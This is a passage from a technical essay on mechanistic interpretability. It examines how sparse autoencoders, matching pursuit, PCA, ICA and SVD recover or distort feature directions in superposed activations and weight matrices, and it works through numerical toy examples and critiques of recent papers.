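| Random latents | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for frequency and for cosine with the strongest latent | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Matching the cosines made synthetic activations behave much more like real ones when the steps had a fixed length. But the targets without matched cosines were farther from the starting points, which delays the change. When the researchers scaled the steps to that distance, most of the advantage disappeared, and random latents came slightly closer to the real results than cosine-matched ones did. These results come from the paper's table, although its text states the opposite. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the network responds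 to the overlap itself.

### Clusters of similar latents

Latents for related concepts also tend to have similar directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Bricken and colleagues (2023) plotted decoder directions with UMAP, latents for similar concepts appeared close together. When Bricken and colleagues trained a larger SAE, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

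These clusters resemble the clusters of words in the bag-of-words models, but they are weaker evidence for overlap between co-occurring features. When one latent splits into several, the new latents can divide the old one's inputs among them. The new latents then have similar directions because they represent variants of the same thing, even though they may rarely be active together.

A result from Leask and colleagues seems to connect similar directions with co-activation. They trained two SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents, on layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2 and compared them. For pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine agreed closely with the similarity of their activations (R² = 0.87). In one pair with a cosine of 0.99, both latents responded strongly to the same inputs.

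However, each of these pairs contains one latent from each SAE. Pairs with a high cosine are mostly two copies of the same latent, so they respond to the same inputs. Within one SAE, two such copies would be redundant, and training for sparsity discourages activating both. The result is useful for matching latents between dictionaries, but it doesn't show that similar latents in one dictionary are active together. Co-active pairs in layer 1 also have an average cosine of only 0.29, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

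Leask and colleagues also found that the decoder directions of a large SAE often share components. They trained a second SAE on the large one's 49,152 directions, using 2,304 latents with about four active at a time. It explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

Such composite latents can overlap even if the network's features don't. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one, which is sparser. Suppose the directions for "blue", "square" and "circle" are orthogonal and have length one. The composite directions are then

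(blue + square)/√2 and (blue + circle)/√2,

and their cosine is 0.5. These two latents are never active together, because a shape can't be both a square and a circle. In the network, "blue" and "square" do occur together and are orthogonal.

### Choosing directions one at a time

A sparse autoencoder built for conditional orthogonality gives a result that looks like a local almost-orthogonal basis. *From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced it, and Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) examined it further in a companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Both papers measure overlap with the Babel function, which adds up the overlaps between one direction and a group of r others. For directions D_1, …, D_p of length one,

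μ₁(r) = max Σ_{i∈S} |⟨D_i, D_j⟩|,

where the maximum is over all groups S of r directions and all directions j outside S. Suppose the largest overlaps of one direction are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and no other direction gives larger sums. The Babel function is then 0.5 for r = 1, 0.8 for r = 2 and 1.0 for r = 3.

The companion paper's formula omits the requirement that S contain r directions. Without this requirement, the largest sum would include all the other directions in the dictionary, whatever the value of r. The function is also limited as a test of the geometry because it ignores signs, so it can't distinguish constructive from destructive interference, and because it describes the worst-placed direction instead of a typical one.

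A standard SAE computes all of its latents in a single pass. The new one uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects them one at a time:

1. Subtract a learned constant vector from the activation. The result is the first residual, the part that the SAE still has to explain.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every direction in the dictionary, and select the direction with the largest one.
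3. Use that inner product as the latent's activation, and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps.

After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the direction that the algorithm has just selected. If the direction D has length one and the residual is r, the latent's activation is z = ⟨D, r⟩, and

⟨D, r − zD⟩ = z − z = 0.

Costa and colleagues trained this SAE and four standard ones on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with dictionaries of 1,000 directions. The matching-pursuit SAE's dictionary had higher Babel scores than the others, so its directions overlapped more. But the directions this SAE selected for each image had lower scores. Among the standard SAEs, those with the most overlap in their dictionaries also had the most overlap in the directions they selected.

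Both papers report the same pattern for large vision models. One passage in the companion paper's appendix reverses this pattern, with low scores for the whole dictionary and high scores for the selected directions. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the caption of the figure it describes, the paper's main text and the score's definition, under which a higher score means more overlap.

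The selection rule favours this result, so it is weak evidence about the geometry of the network. If a direction has a cosine of c with the last selected direction, its inner product with the residual is at most √(1 − c²) times the residual's length, which is 60 per cent of that length for c = 0.8. The rule is therefore less likely to select directions that overlap with the last choice, whether or not their features are present.

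In some cases, the algorithm replaces two overlapping features with an orthogonal pair. Suppose that a dictionary contains the correct directions for three features:

D_1 = (1, 0), D_2 = (0.8, 0.6), D_3 = (0, 1).

If the first feature is present with value 1 and the second with value 0.5, the activation is (1.4, 0.3). Its inner products with the three directions are 1.4, 1.3 and 0.3, so matching pursuit selects D_1 with value 1.4. The residual is (0, 0.3), and its inner products are 0, 0.18 and 0.3, so matching pursuit then selects D_3 and reconstructs the activation perfectly. The selected directions are orthogonal, but the directions of the two features that are present have an inner product of 0.8, and the third feature is absent.

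The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations of four vision models better than standard SAEs with the same number of active latents. It therefore describes activations efficiently, but the example shows that even an exact description can contain the wrong features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges that the method assumes conditionally orthogonal features and may work poorly for other kinds of structure.

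### When latents and features have different geometry

The difficulty isn't specific to matching pursuit. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that exact reconstruction doesn't tie the directions of two latents to how often they are active together. They measure joint activity with

ρ = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²]),

where h_j and h_k are the latents' activations and E is the average over inputs. This quantity is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

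Their proof uses two simple cases. In the first, every activation is a positive number z times a fixed vector g. One latent handles inputs with z up to 2 and another handles the rest. Both have the direction g, so their cosine is 1, and ρ is 0 because they are never active together. In the second case, every activation is z(g_1 + g_2), where g_1 and g_2 are orthogonal unit vectors. Two latents with these directions have a cosine of 0, and ρ is 1 because both are active with the same value z.

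An SAE can represent the same activations either with identical directions that are never used together or with orthogonal directions that are always used together. Because g_1 + g_2 is a fixed vector, all the activations in the second case lie along one line, so an SAE could also divide them by size, as in the first case.

Training for sparsity narrows the choice, but it favours fewer active latents over the network's own features. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have orthogonal directions e1 and e2, and both features have value 1 in passages about dogs. An SAE with one latent for each feature has a summed activation of 2 on these passages. A single latent with the direction (e1 + e2)/√2 reconstructs them equally well with an activation of 1.41. Suvorikova and colleagues show that a penalty on the summed activations always favours this kind of replacement, which researchers call absorption. The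 "animal" latent is then active only for other animals.

Absorption reverses the relation between overlap and co-occurrence. The two features are orthogonal and occur together in passages about dogs, but after absorption the two latents have a cosine of 0.71 and are never active together.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same distortion in trained SAEs. Its synthetic data came from 20 known concepts: 11 parents and nine children, with three children for each of three parents. Two common types of SAE pulled the children's directions towards those of their parents. A third type, the Matryoshka SAE, kept the levels apart but created negative overlap between siblings. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the geometry both between and within levels when siblings overlapped only moderately. When siblings overlapped strongly, it still separated the levels but became less accurate within them,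 as expected from its selection rule.

A dictionary that is too small causes a different problem. Suvorikova and colleagues cite work by Chanin and others (2025) on "feature hedging", in which correlated features distort narrow SAEs. A calculation with two features shows how this can happen.

Suppose that feature 1 is active on 10 per cent of inputs and feature 2 on 4 per cent, always together with feature 1. Both have value 1 when present, and their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal. The SAE has only one latent and no biases. If the latent's direction d has length one, its best activation is the inner product of d with the network's activation. The SAE should therefore choose d to make the average square of this inner product as large as possible. With d = (cos θ, sin θ), that average is

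0.06 cos²θ + 0.04 (cos θ + sin θ)².

It is largest when tan θ = 1/2, which gives d = (0.89, 0.45).

| Direction of the latent | Error with feature 1 alone | Error with both features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| (0.89, 0.45) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Tilting the latent towards feature 2 halves the average error, so training favours a direction that matches neither feature. If the two features were independent and just as frequent, the second component would be only 0.07. With two latents, the SAE could represent both features exactly, although sparsity might still cause absorption.

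This distortion can also make latents overlap. Suppose three features have orthogonal directions. The first two never occur together, and each has the same relation to the third, which has no latent of its own. If the SAE can activate only one latent per input, the best directions for its two latents are (0.89, 0, 0.45) and (0, 0.89, 0.45), which have a cosine of 0.2.

### Weighting overlap by co-activation

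A fairer test would consider directions and activations at the same time. For latents with directions of length one, Suvorikova and colleagues expand the average squared length of an SAE's reconstruction, before adding its constant term, as

E‖Σ h_j d_j‖² = Σ E[h_j²] + 2 Σ_{j<k} E[h_j h_k] ⟨d_j, d_k⟩.

The first sum is what the latents would contribute if they were all orthogonal. The second contains the effect of overlap, so we can use the term E[h_j h_k] ⟨d_j, d_k⟩ to measure each pair's overlap. It is zero if the two latents are orthogonal or never active together. A positive term means their contributions reinforce each other, and a negative term means they partly cancel.

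Some overlap on shared inputs occurs by chance, because two independent latents are sometimes active together. Replacing E[h_j h_k] with the covariance, E[h_j h_k] − E[h_j]E[h_k], removes this part. In the following examples, each latent is active on 5 per cent of inputs, always with value 1:

| Pair of latents | Cosine | Inputs with both active | Weighted overlap | Weighted overlap with covariance |
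|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, never together | 1 | 0% | 0 | −0.0025 |
| Orthogonal, always together | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Partly overlapping, usually together | 0.3 | 4% | 0.0120 | 0.0113 |
| Opposite directions, independent | −1 | 0.25% | −0.0025 | 0 |

In the "animal" and "dog" example, absorption raises the cosine from 0 to 0.71 but leaves the weighted overlap at zero. However, the weighted overlap can miss real overlap between features. If "blue" and "square" had a cosine of 0.3 in the network and the SAE used one latent for blue squares, the measure would not count their overlap. This makes a low total weaker evidence that the features are orthogonal.

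The GPT-2 averages imply that overlap accounts for about 39 per cent of the reconstruction's squared length. This rough estimate again assumes that the strongest two latents have 49 and 10 per cent of the summed activation, that the other 19 share the rest equally, and that cosines are otherwise unrelated to strength. If all 21 latents were equally strong, overlap would account for 85 per cent. An unweighted average of cosines exaggerates the effect of overlap because most pairs consist of two weak latents.

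The shared component may explain much of the remaining 39 per cent. If the activations have similar lengths, an average cosine of 0.42 between prompts implies that about 42 per cent of their squared length comes from a component they all share. The covariance version would remove this component, but it requires the activations of individual latents.

Even the covariance version needs a comparison with other pairs. Researchers could shuffle the directions among latents that are active about equally often, leave the activations unchanged, and recalculate the total. A real total higher than the shuffled totals would mean that latents with positive covariance overlap more than their frequency would predict, which would support the view that co-occurring features share directions. If co-occurring features instead form a local almost-orthogonal basis, the real total should be closer to zero than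 the shuffled totals, as long as the dictionary's directions tend to overlap positively.

The result should also hold for more than one dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same data from a very small language model, changing only the random starting point. They matched latents between SAEs and calculated an average mismatch, on a scale from 0 for identical activation patterns to 2 for latents that are never active together. For stories about animals, the mismatch between different SAEs was 1.03. Comparing an SAE with itself gave about 0.38 rather than 0, because their matching method deliberately spreads each latent over several partners. In larger models, the weakest latents, which together had 10 per cent of the total squared activation, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch. This is another reason to give weak latents less weight.

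Repeating the measurement with new starting points wouldn't reveal a distortion that every SAE shares. To detect one, researchers could generate artificial activations from orthogonal directions, keeping the co-occurrence pattern of the real data, and train the same kind of SAE on them. Any weighted overlap in the resulting dictionary would come from the SAE, so only overlap beyond that amount in the dictionary trained on real activations would be evidence about the network.

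## Reading features from activations

Researchers who have a network's activations usually don't know its feature directions. PCA isn't generally a sound way to find them in a layer in superposition, but Elhage and colleagues suggested that it might be usable for features that occur together. If such features hardly overlap in real networks, as in the toy models, one could apply PCA to activations from inputs on which they are active. Even in the toy models, however, PCA would find only the subspace that the features span, not the features themselves.

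### The local non-superposition assumption

Suppose we choose a collection of inputs on which the only active features belong to a set S. The local non-superposition assumption is that, on these inputs,

h = Σ_{i∈S} x_i w_i, with ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ ≈ 0 for all i ≠ j in S.

The layer's other features still have directions in the same space, but their values are zero, so they add nothing to the activation. "Local" therefore refers to a restricted set of inputs, not to a part of the layer.

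The set can't have more features than the layer has dimensions, because some of their directions must then overlap. The features also have to vary across the chosen inputs. PCA first subtracts the average activation, which removes any feature that has the same value on every input. If all the inputs are passages about animals, for example, this could remove a general "animal" feature.

Features from outside the set also have to be rare on the chosen inputs. In the 2022 model with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, suppose we keep only inputs on which the first set is active, and the second set is active on 5 per cent of them. The first set's values have a variance of 0.083 in every direction. The ten features of the second set are active together, so they add 0.123 to the variance along their sum and only 0.004 in any perpendicular direction. The leading principal component is then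 the sum of the second set, so even 5 per cent is too often. This condition is hard to meet in real text, because passages about one topic still differ in grammar, tone and much else.

### What orthogonality gives

If the conditions hold and we know w_i, we can read the feature by taking the inner product of w_i with h. For directions of length one, this is exactly x_i, whatever values the other members of its set take. We don't need to know the other members' directions, or even how many there are.

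Orthogonality helps us use feature directions we already know, but it isn't enough to find them. Ten orthogonal feature directions span a ten-dimensional subspace, which has infinitely many other orthogonal bases. Any method for finding the features must use some other criterion to choose among these bases.

### What PCA finds

PCA chooses directions by their variance, which doesn't help with the 2022 data. When a correlated set is active, its values are independent and each has variance 1/12. Take any direction of length one in the set's subspace, u = Σ c_i w_i, where the squares of the weights c_i add up to one. The variance of the activations along u is

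Σ c_i² · 1/12 = 1/12.

Every direction in the subspace has the same variance, so PCA cannot distinguish w_1 from an equal mixture of all ten features. In practice, sampling noise would determine the components, and each would mix many features.

The result also depends on how the researcher prepares the data. Without centring, which means subtracting the average activation, PCA uses the mean square along each direction instead of the variance. All ten features have a positive average, so the direction in which they rise together has by far the largest mean square. The same direction comes first if the researcher centres the data but includes inputs on which the set is absent:

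| Activations from a set of ten features | Along the sum of the features | Along any direction orthogonal to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Set always active, centred | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Set always active, not centred | 2.58 | 0.083 |
| Set active on 5% of inputs, centred | 0.123 | 0.004 |

In the last two rows, PCA identifies one direction reliably, but that direction represents how active the whole set is. The other nine components are still arbitrary.

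Correlated values produce a different error. If two features have orthogonal directions, equal variance σ² and value correlation ρ, the principal components are their sum and their difference, with variances

σ²(1 + ρ) and σ²(1 − ρ).

This is true for any positive ρ, however small. For the apparent sizes of an animal's two eyes, the sum would show how close the animal is, and the difference would show which way it is facing. Both are sensible descriptions, so a researcher could easily mistake these components for the features the network represents. Being able to name a component is therefore weak evidence that it is a feature.

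### What can fix the directions

Unequal variances can determine the directions if the feature values are uncorrelated. Each w_i is then a principal component, and the variance along it is the feature's variance. But when the variances are similar, even a slight correlation can rotate the principal components well away from the feature directions. If one feature has 10 per cent more variance than another and their correlation is 0.1, the leading component lies 32 degrees from the direction of the higher-variance feature, compared with 45 degrees for an equal mixture of the two.

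A more dependable method uses labels. If we know the value of x_1 on each input, we can train a probe, a simple model that predicts a labelled property from the activation. When the directions are orthogonal and the activations are noiseless, least-squares regression gives a probe that reads along w_1, even if the features' values are correlated. A common shortcut is to subtract the average activation where x_1 is low from the average where it is high. This is less reliable because another feature correlated with x_1 will also differ between the two groups. If that feature's average rises by half as much as x_1's, the difference points 27 degrees away from w_1.

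Independent component analysis (ICA) needs no labels. It first whitens the activations, which gives every direction the same variance. PCA cannot distinguish between directions after this step, but ICA searches for the rotation whose coordinates look least like a normal distribution. Mixtures of independent values tend to look more normal than the values themselves. In the 2022 data, a single active feature has a kurtosis of 1.8, an equal mixture of two has 2.4, and an equal mixture of ten has 2.88, close to the normal distribution's 3. The single features are the farthest from normal, so ICA can recover their directions, up to sign and scale.

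*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, explains why these conditions may fail in a real network. Classical ICA requires the sources to be independent and exactly as many as the dimensions. Restricting the inputs to a suitable collection can help with both requirements, since the number of active features may be small enough and features that always occur together can still have independent values.

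Across all inputs, co-occurrence makes the features dependent. If a set is active on 5 per cent of inputs, each of its features has a kurtosis of about 34, but the difference between two of them has a kurtosis of 48. A search for the most extreme kurtosis would therefore select the difference over either feature. ICA could recover the toy features from inputs on which the set is active, but not reliably from the full data.

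Researchers have so far mostly applied ICA to unrestricted text. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted it to a million activations per layer from three small language models run on a general collection of documents. They tried to label 150 randomly chosen components using the text that activated each one most strongly. They labeled 142, 127 of them with high confidence, and a second expert judged 121 of those 127 labels to be supported. One GPT-2 component responded to "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in a single sentence.

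Liu and Han also trained classifiers that could use only a few components at a time. ICA components gave consistently better accuracy than principal components and were competitive with SAE latents. This supports the view that the shape of a distribution is more informative about features than its variance. But ICA produces at most as many components as the layer has dimensions, so on general text it can't recover all the features of a layer in superposition. The financial component could also be a sum of several features that tend to occur together. Liu and Han note that ICA takes little compute to refit and may be useful for finding directions specific to a task or a kind of text, which would be closer to the 2022 proposal.

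### When sparse autoencoders find combinations

A small experiment shows that sparsity doesn't necessarily determine the directions either. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden activations of the two-dimensional toy model described earlier. That model stores two mutually exclusive x features at opposite ends of one axis and two y features at opposite ends of the other. Each input contains one feature of each kind, so the two features present are always orthogonal.

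The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, each combining one x feature with one y feature. In the first version of the data, the two active features always had equal values, and only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings found any original feature. In the second version, the two values were independent, and the SAEs learned the combinations even more consistently. Some SAEs found original features with high learning rates and a low sparsity penalty, but other runs with the same settings found combinations and had lower loss.

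The sparsity penalty explains this preference. Suppose the active features have values u and v. Latents along the original axes have a summed activation of u + v. Latents along the diagonals also reconstruct the activation exactly, using (u + v)/√2 along one diagonal and |u − v|/√2 along the other, for a total of

√2 · max(u, v).

If the values are always equal, using the diagonals instead of the original axes reduces the penalty by 29 per cent. If they are independent and uniform, the average penalty falls from 1 to 0.94. Reconstruction is perfect with either set of axes, so no other term in the loss offsets even this small reduction.

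A reader of the experiment objected that the SAEs had not failed, because the plane has infinitely many orthogonal bases and the activations contain no information about which one the experimenters intended. The four diagonal directions also form two antipodal pairs at right angles to each other, so a researcher who checked only for orthogonality would accept them.

The objection is correct for methods that use only the covariance. In the second version of the data, however, the activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. The kurtosis is 1.8 along those axes and 2.4 along the diagonals, so ICA would recover the original features. The activations therefore contain the information about the basis, but the SAE's loss is lower for a different one.

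### If the features overlap

Constructive interference undermines the simple readout. Let w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose both features have value 0.5. The activation is (0.8, 0.4), and projecting it onto w_1 gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. A probe can correct this by reading along (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to w_2:

0.8 − 0.75 · 0.4 = 0.5.

A probe can therefore work without the local non-superposition assumption, as long as the active features' directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. However, the corrected probe is more sensitive to noise because it is longer. For two directions with cosine c, its length is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 in this example and 3.2 at a cosine of 0.95. No probe can separate the features if they have merged.

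Even an accurate probe can mislead when a layer doesn't store a feature separately. A probe trained on ordinary text will then also use other features that tend to occur with that one, because they help predict the label. In the bag-of-words model that Prieto and colleagues trained, the word "Beatles" was easy to recover in its usual context but not on its own. A probe for that word might mostly detect passages about the band. Testing it on passages that name the band's members but not the band would show how much it depends on context.

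PCA handles overlap even less well, because its components are always orthogonal. For two features with equal variance, cosine c and value correlation ρ, the components are again the sum and the difference, with variances

σ²(1 + c)(1 + ρ) and σ²(1 − c)(1 − ρ).

The cosine between two features' directions and the correlation between their values have the same effect on the variances PCA finds. Independent features with a cosine of 0.6 produce the same variances as orthogonal features with a value correlation of 0.6. So PCA can't be used to test whether co-occurring features overlap, even on perfectly chosen inputs.

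ICA can recover overlapping feature directions if the feature values are independent, because whitening makes those directions orthogonal. But ICA also forces its components to be uncorrelated, which amounts to assuming that all correlation in the activations comes from overlapping directions. If the values of two features are correlated, it therefore can't recover both features exactly.

### PCA on a single context

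Several recent studies have applied PCA to activations from one context, though not to test the 2022 claim. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk across it, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. They averaged the activations from each word's recent appearances and applied PCA to the 16 averages. As the context grew, the first two components came to show the grid.

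PCA thus found a plane whose meaning came from the context, but the two components aren't necessarily features. A regular square grid has the same variance along its rows and columns, so PCA could place its axes at any angle to them. The plots also reflected word frequency. The middle of the grid was wider than the edges because a random walk visits the middle more often.

In a second experiment, Park, Lee and colleagues used the days of the week and linked non-adjacent days to form a new ring. The first two components still showed the usual order of the week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. Given enough context, the model followed the new order well, so it must have represented it. The plot is weaker evidence, because a circular arrangement of the days can produce further waves like those described earlier for the months. A wave with two cycles per week places days that are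 three apart next to each other. If the new ring linked those days, it could appear in the third and fourth components regardless of the context. Repeating the PCA on ordinary text about weekdays would test this explanation.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When half of the context came from each, they found both shapes. They emphasise that the shapes lay in orthogonal subspaces, but this would be true of any two shapes that appear in different principal components, which are always orthogonal. They list measuring the angles between subspaces and the expected patterns as a next step. Their numerical score for the ring also gives little support to the plots. Lower scores mean neighbouring words are closer together, but the score rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 in a long one, with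 an uncertainty of 0.076.

Their labelled comparison is more convincing. They subtracted the average activation in ring contexts from the average in grid contexts, then added a multiple of the difference to activations in new ring contexts. This moved the model's preference for grid neighbours 45 per cent of the way to its value in a real grid context. Adding random vectors, or vectors computed from shuffled labels, had almost no effect. The difference between the averages is therefore a direction that affects the output, although it may combine many features.

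### Dividing the activations into regions

An algorithm can group similar activations without anyone choosing a topic in advance. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 groups, or regions, per layer. Each region has a centre and ten directions that describe how activations vary around it. Some regions cover a broad theme such as films, and others cover a single word such as "National". *Through the LENS* (2026) applies the same method to models that process both images and text.

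The method has the same rotation ambiguity as PCA on the toy data. If the columns of a matrix V are a region's ten directions, the model of that region depends on them only through VVᵀ. For any rotation Q,

(VQ)(VQ)ᵀ = VQQᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ,

so rotated directions fit the activations equally well. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the meaningful unit is the subspace and not any single direction within it.

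They tested the regions on a benchmark that measures whether researchers can find and change a piece of information inside a model, such as the continent of a named place. A mask trained on labelled examples selected which centres and directions to change. The table gives the accuracy for Gemma-2-2B, with the last column showing a method that uses labels to learn a subspace directly.

| Information to change | PCA | SAE | Regions | Region centres only | Subspace learned from labels |
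|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

The regions did better than PCA and SAEs on every task, except that PCA did better on the multiple-choice task with Llama-3.1-8B (74.3 against 70.5). On the three geographical tasks, the centres alone did just as well as the full regions. Knowing which region an activation belonged to was enough, so these results provide little evidence about the directions inside a region. On the multiple-choice task, accuracy fell by half without those directions.

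Shafran and colleagues also labelled individual directions, giving separate labels to the texts with the highest and lowest values along each one. The human annotators and the language model that did most of the labelling could answer that there was no pattern, but rarely did. Since the directions are arbitrary up to rotation, this suggests that people can find a theme in many mixtures of features. Rotating each region's directions at random and labelling them again would show whether the original directions are easier to interpret than the rotated ones.

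## Reading features from weight matrices

An analyst can examine a network's weights without running the network on any data. Unlike activations, the weights are the same for every input, so an analyst could in principle use them to describe the network's behaviour in general. But the weights don't directly record which features occur together, and overlap between features matters only when those features are active.

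### Equal singular values

Singular value decomposition (SVD) does for a weight matrix W roughly what PCA does for activations. It finds orthogonal directions in the layer and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The directions are the eigenvectors of WWᵀ, and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues.

Suppose a layer has ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features, and each set forms an exact orthonormal basis, so that W = [A B]. Then WWᵀ = 2I, as shown earlier, so every singular value is √2 and every direction in the layer is an eigenvector of WWᵀ. SVD software would still return ten directions, but any ten orthogonal directions would be equally correct, so the ones it returns give no information about the features.

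The singular values don't reveal the sets either. A layer that splits each set into five antipodal pairs also has WWᵀ = 2I, although it performs far worse.

PCA on activations also reflects how features vary together, because the covariance of the activations is WΣWᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the feature values. SVD of the weights is equivalent to PCA on imaginary data in which all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, since Σ is then a multiple of the identity. With the true Σ, if each feature has an antipodal partner in the other set, one direction has about 30 times the variance of any direction orthogonal to it. The activation moves one way along this direction when set A is active and the other way when set B is, so the direction separates the sets, although it isn't a feature itself.

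In most real matrices the singular values differ, so SVD returns definite directions. But like principal components, these directions can't include every feature of a layer in superposition. An analyst could read the feature directions from the columns of W in the toy model without using SVD, but in a trained network the columns often belong to neurons, each of which may respond to several features.

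### Strong weights that rarely matter

Now suppose the analyst knows the feature directions. In the earlier example, set A has the directions e1 and e2 and set B has −e1 and −e2, so the overlap matrix WᵀW contains an entry of −1 for each pair of opposite features. These entries look like strong inhibitory connections, since each feature appears to suppress its opposite as strongly as it supports itself.

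If only set A is active, the −1 entries make the raw readouts of set B negative, and the ReLU sets them to 0, which is what they would be without those entries. The −1 entries therefore affect the output only when both sets are active. If each set is active independently on a fraction p = 0.05 of inputs, both are active on 5 per cent of the inputs that contain A. On the other 95 per cent, A's own block of the matrix, which is the identity, fully describes how the model reconstructs A's features.

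We can measure an entry's importance by setting it to zero and recalculating the loss. Removing the −1 entry through which a feature of B affects its opposite in A corrects the readout of A's feature whenever both sets are active. The squared error in those cases averaged 1/6, so the expected loss falls by p²/6, or 0.0004. Removing the entry of 1 through which A's feature supports its own readout raises the loss by p/3 − p²/6, or 0.0163. The two entries have the same size, but removing the second changes the loss 39 times as much.

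These figures depend on which features are in the same set. If e1 and −e1 were in the same set, removing the −1 entry from the same matrix would lower the loss by p/6, or 0.0083, which is 20 times as much as before.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

The example suggests multiplying each connection by a measure of how often its two features are active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes two such measures from earlier work at Anthropic. Both start from a virtual weight V, the effective connection between two features, found by multiplying all the matrices between them. In the toy autoencoder, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW.

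If a_s is the activation of the source feature and a_t that of the target, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = V · E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)],

where 1(a_t > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to inputs on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t].

The table shows the results of applying both to the connections into the first feature of set A, with p = 0.05 and the model's output as the target's activation.

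| Source of the connection | Weight | ERA | TWERA | Change in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature itself | 1 | 0.0246 | 0.668 | +0.0163 |
| The other feature in set A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its opposite in set B | −1 | −0.0004 | −0.0043 | −0.0004 |

Both measures reduce the apparent inhibition to almost nothing, which agrees with its small effect on the loss. However, they count only inputs on which the target is active, so they miss cases in which a negative weight has turned the target off. This happens here half of the time when both sets are active, because the feature from B turns off its opposite.

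An analyst can also restrict the matrix to features active on a chosen kind of input, which applies the local non-superposition assumption to weights. For inputs that contain only set A, the restricted matrix is the identity. But the analyst still needs data to know which features to keep.

### Interference weights in toy models

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference weights, which are connections that exist only because features share dimensions. They treated the toy autoencoder as a circuit that copies each feature from input to output, then measured how removing each entry of WᵀW changed the loss. They present their findings as preliminary.

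Their basic model had 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature was active on 2 per cent of inputs. They stopped training early because the weights then looked more like those of a real language model. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point. The connections that mattered were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Longer training gave the interference weights more structure, but they still didn't match between models.

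This suggests training the network twice and keeping the connections that recur, a test that needs no data statistics. The test works in this model because the features are uncorrelated. With correlated features, the overlaps can also recur, as they did in the artificial classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained. A connection that does nothing useful could therefore recur because the data put the same two features close together each time.

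The size of a weight doesn't reliably distinguish useful weights from interference either. Olah and colleagues built a second model with a more complex circuit, in which 128 features shared 16 dimensions and many features affected others. The useful and interference weights in this model overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

Olah and colleagues also tried a version with two sets of 100 features. Each input contained two random features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within each set, and some were very large and negative. These negative weights can never reduce the readout of a feature that is present, because features from different sets never appear together.

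They describe the sets as correlated, but the features in a set co-occur barely more often than chance would predict. If the two sets are equally common and each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, two features from the same set are both active on 0.0101 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for independent features. The experiment therefore shows what happens when sets exclude each other, but doesn't test how a network arranges features that often occur together.

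### Large weights in a trained transformer

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a one-layer language model with 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. They calculated about 331 million virtual weights between its input tokens, positions, learned features and output tokens. The features came from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of one part of the network from that part's input.

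One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

We can calculate the harm from such a weight exactly. Suppose that the weight w adds to the score of output token j, and that the model gives this token probability p_j. When "IN" is the current token, removing the weight changes the loss by

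log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−w))),

plus w if j is the correct next token. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", the extra term never applies. For a positive w the logarithm is negative, so removing the weight always lowers the loss. The change is tiny if the model already considers the token very unlikely. With w = 3 and p_j = 0.001, for example, the loss falls by 0.00095.

Because the effect on the loss is expensive to calculate for every weight, Turner and colleagues also defined a cheaper quantity, effectiveness, which measures how much a weight changes the output probabilities in either direction. For a weight that acts directly on an output token, it is

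½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)],

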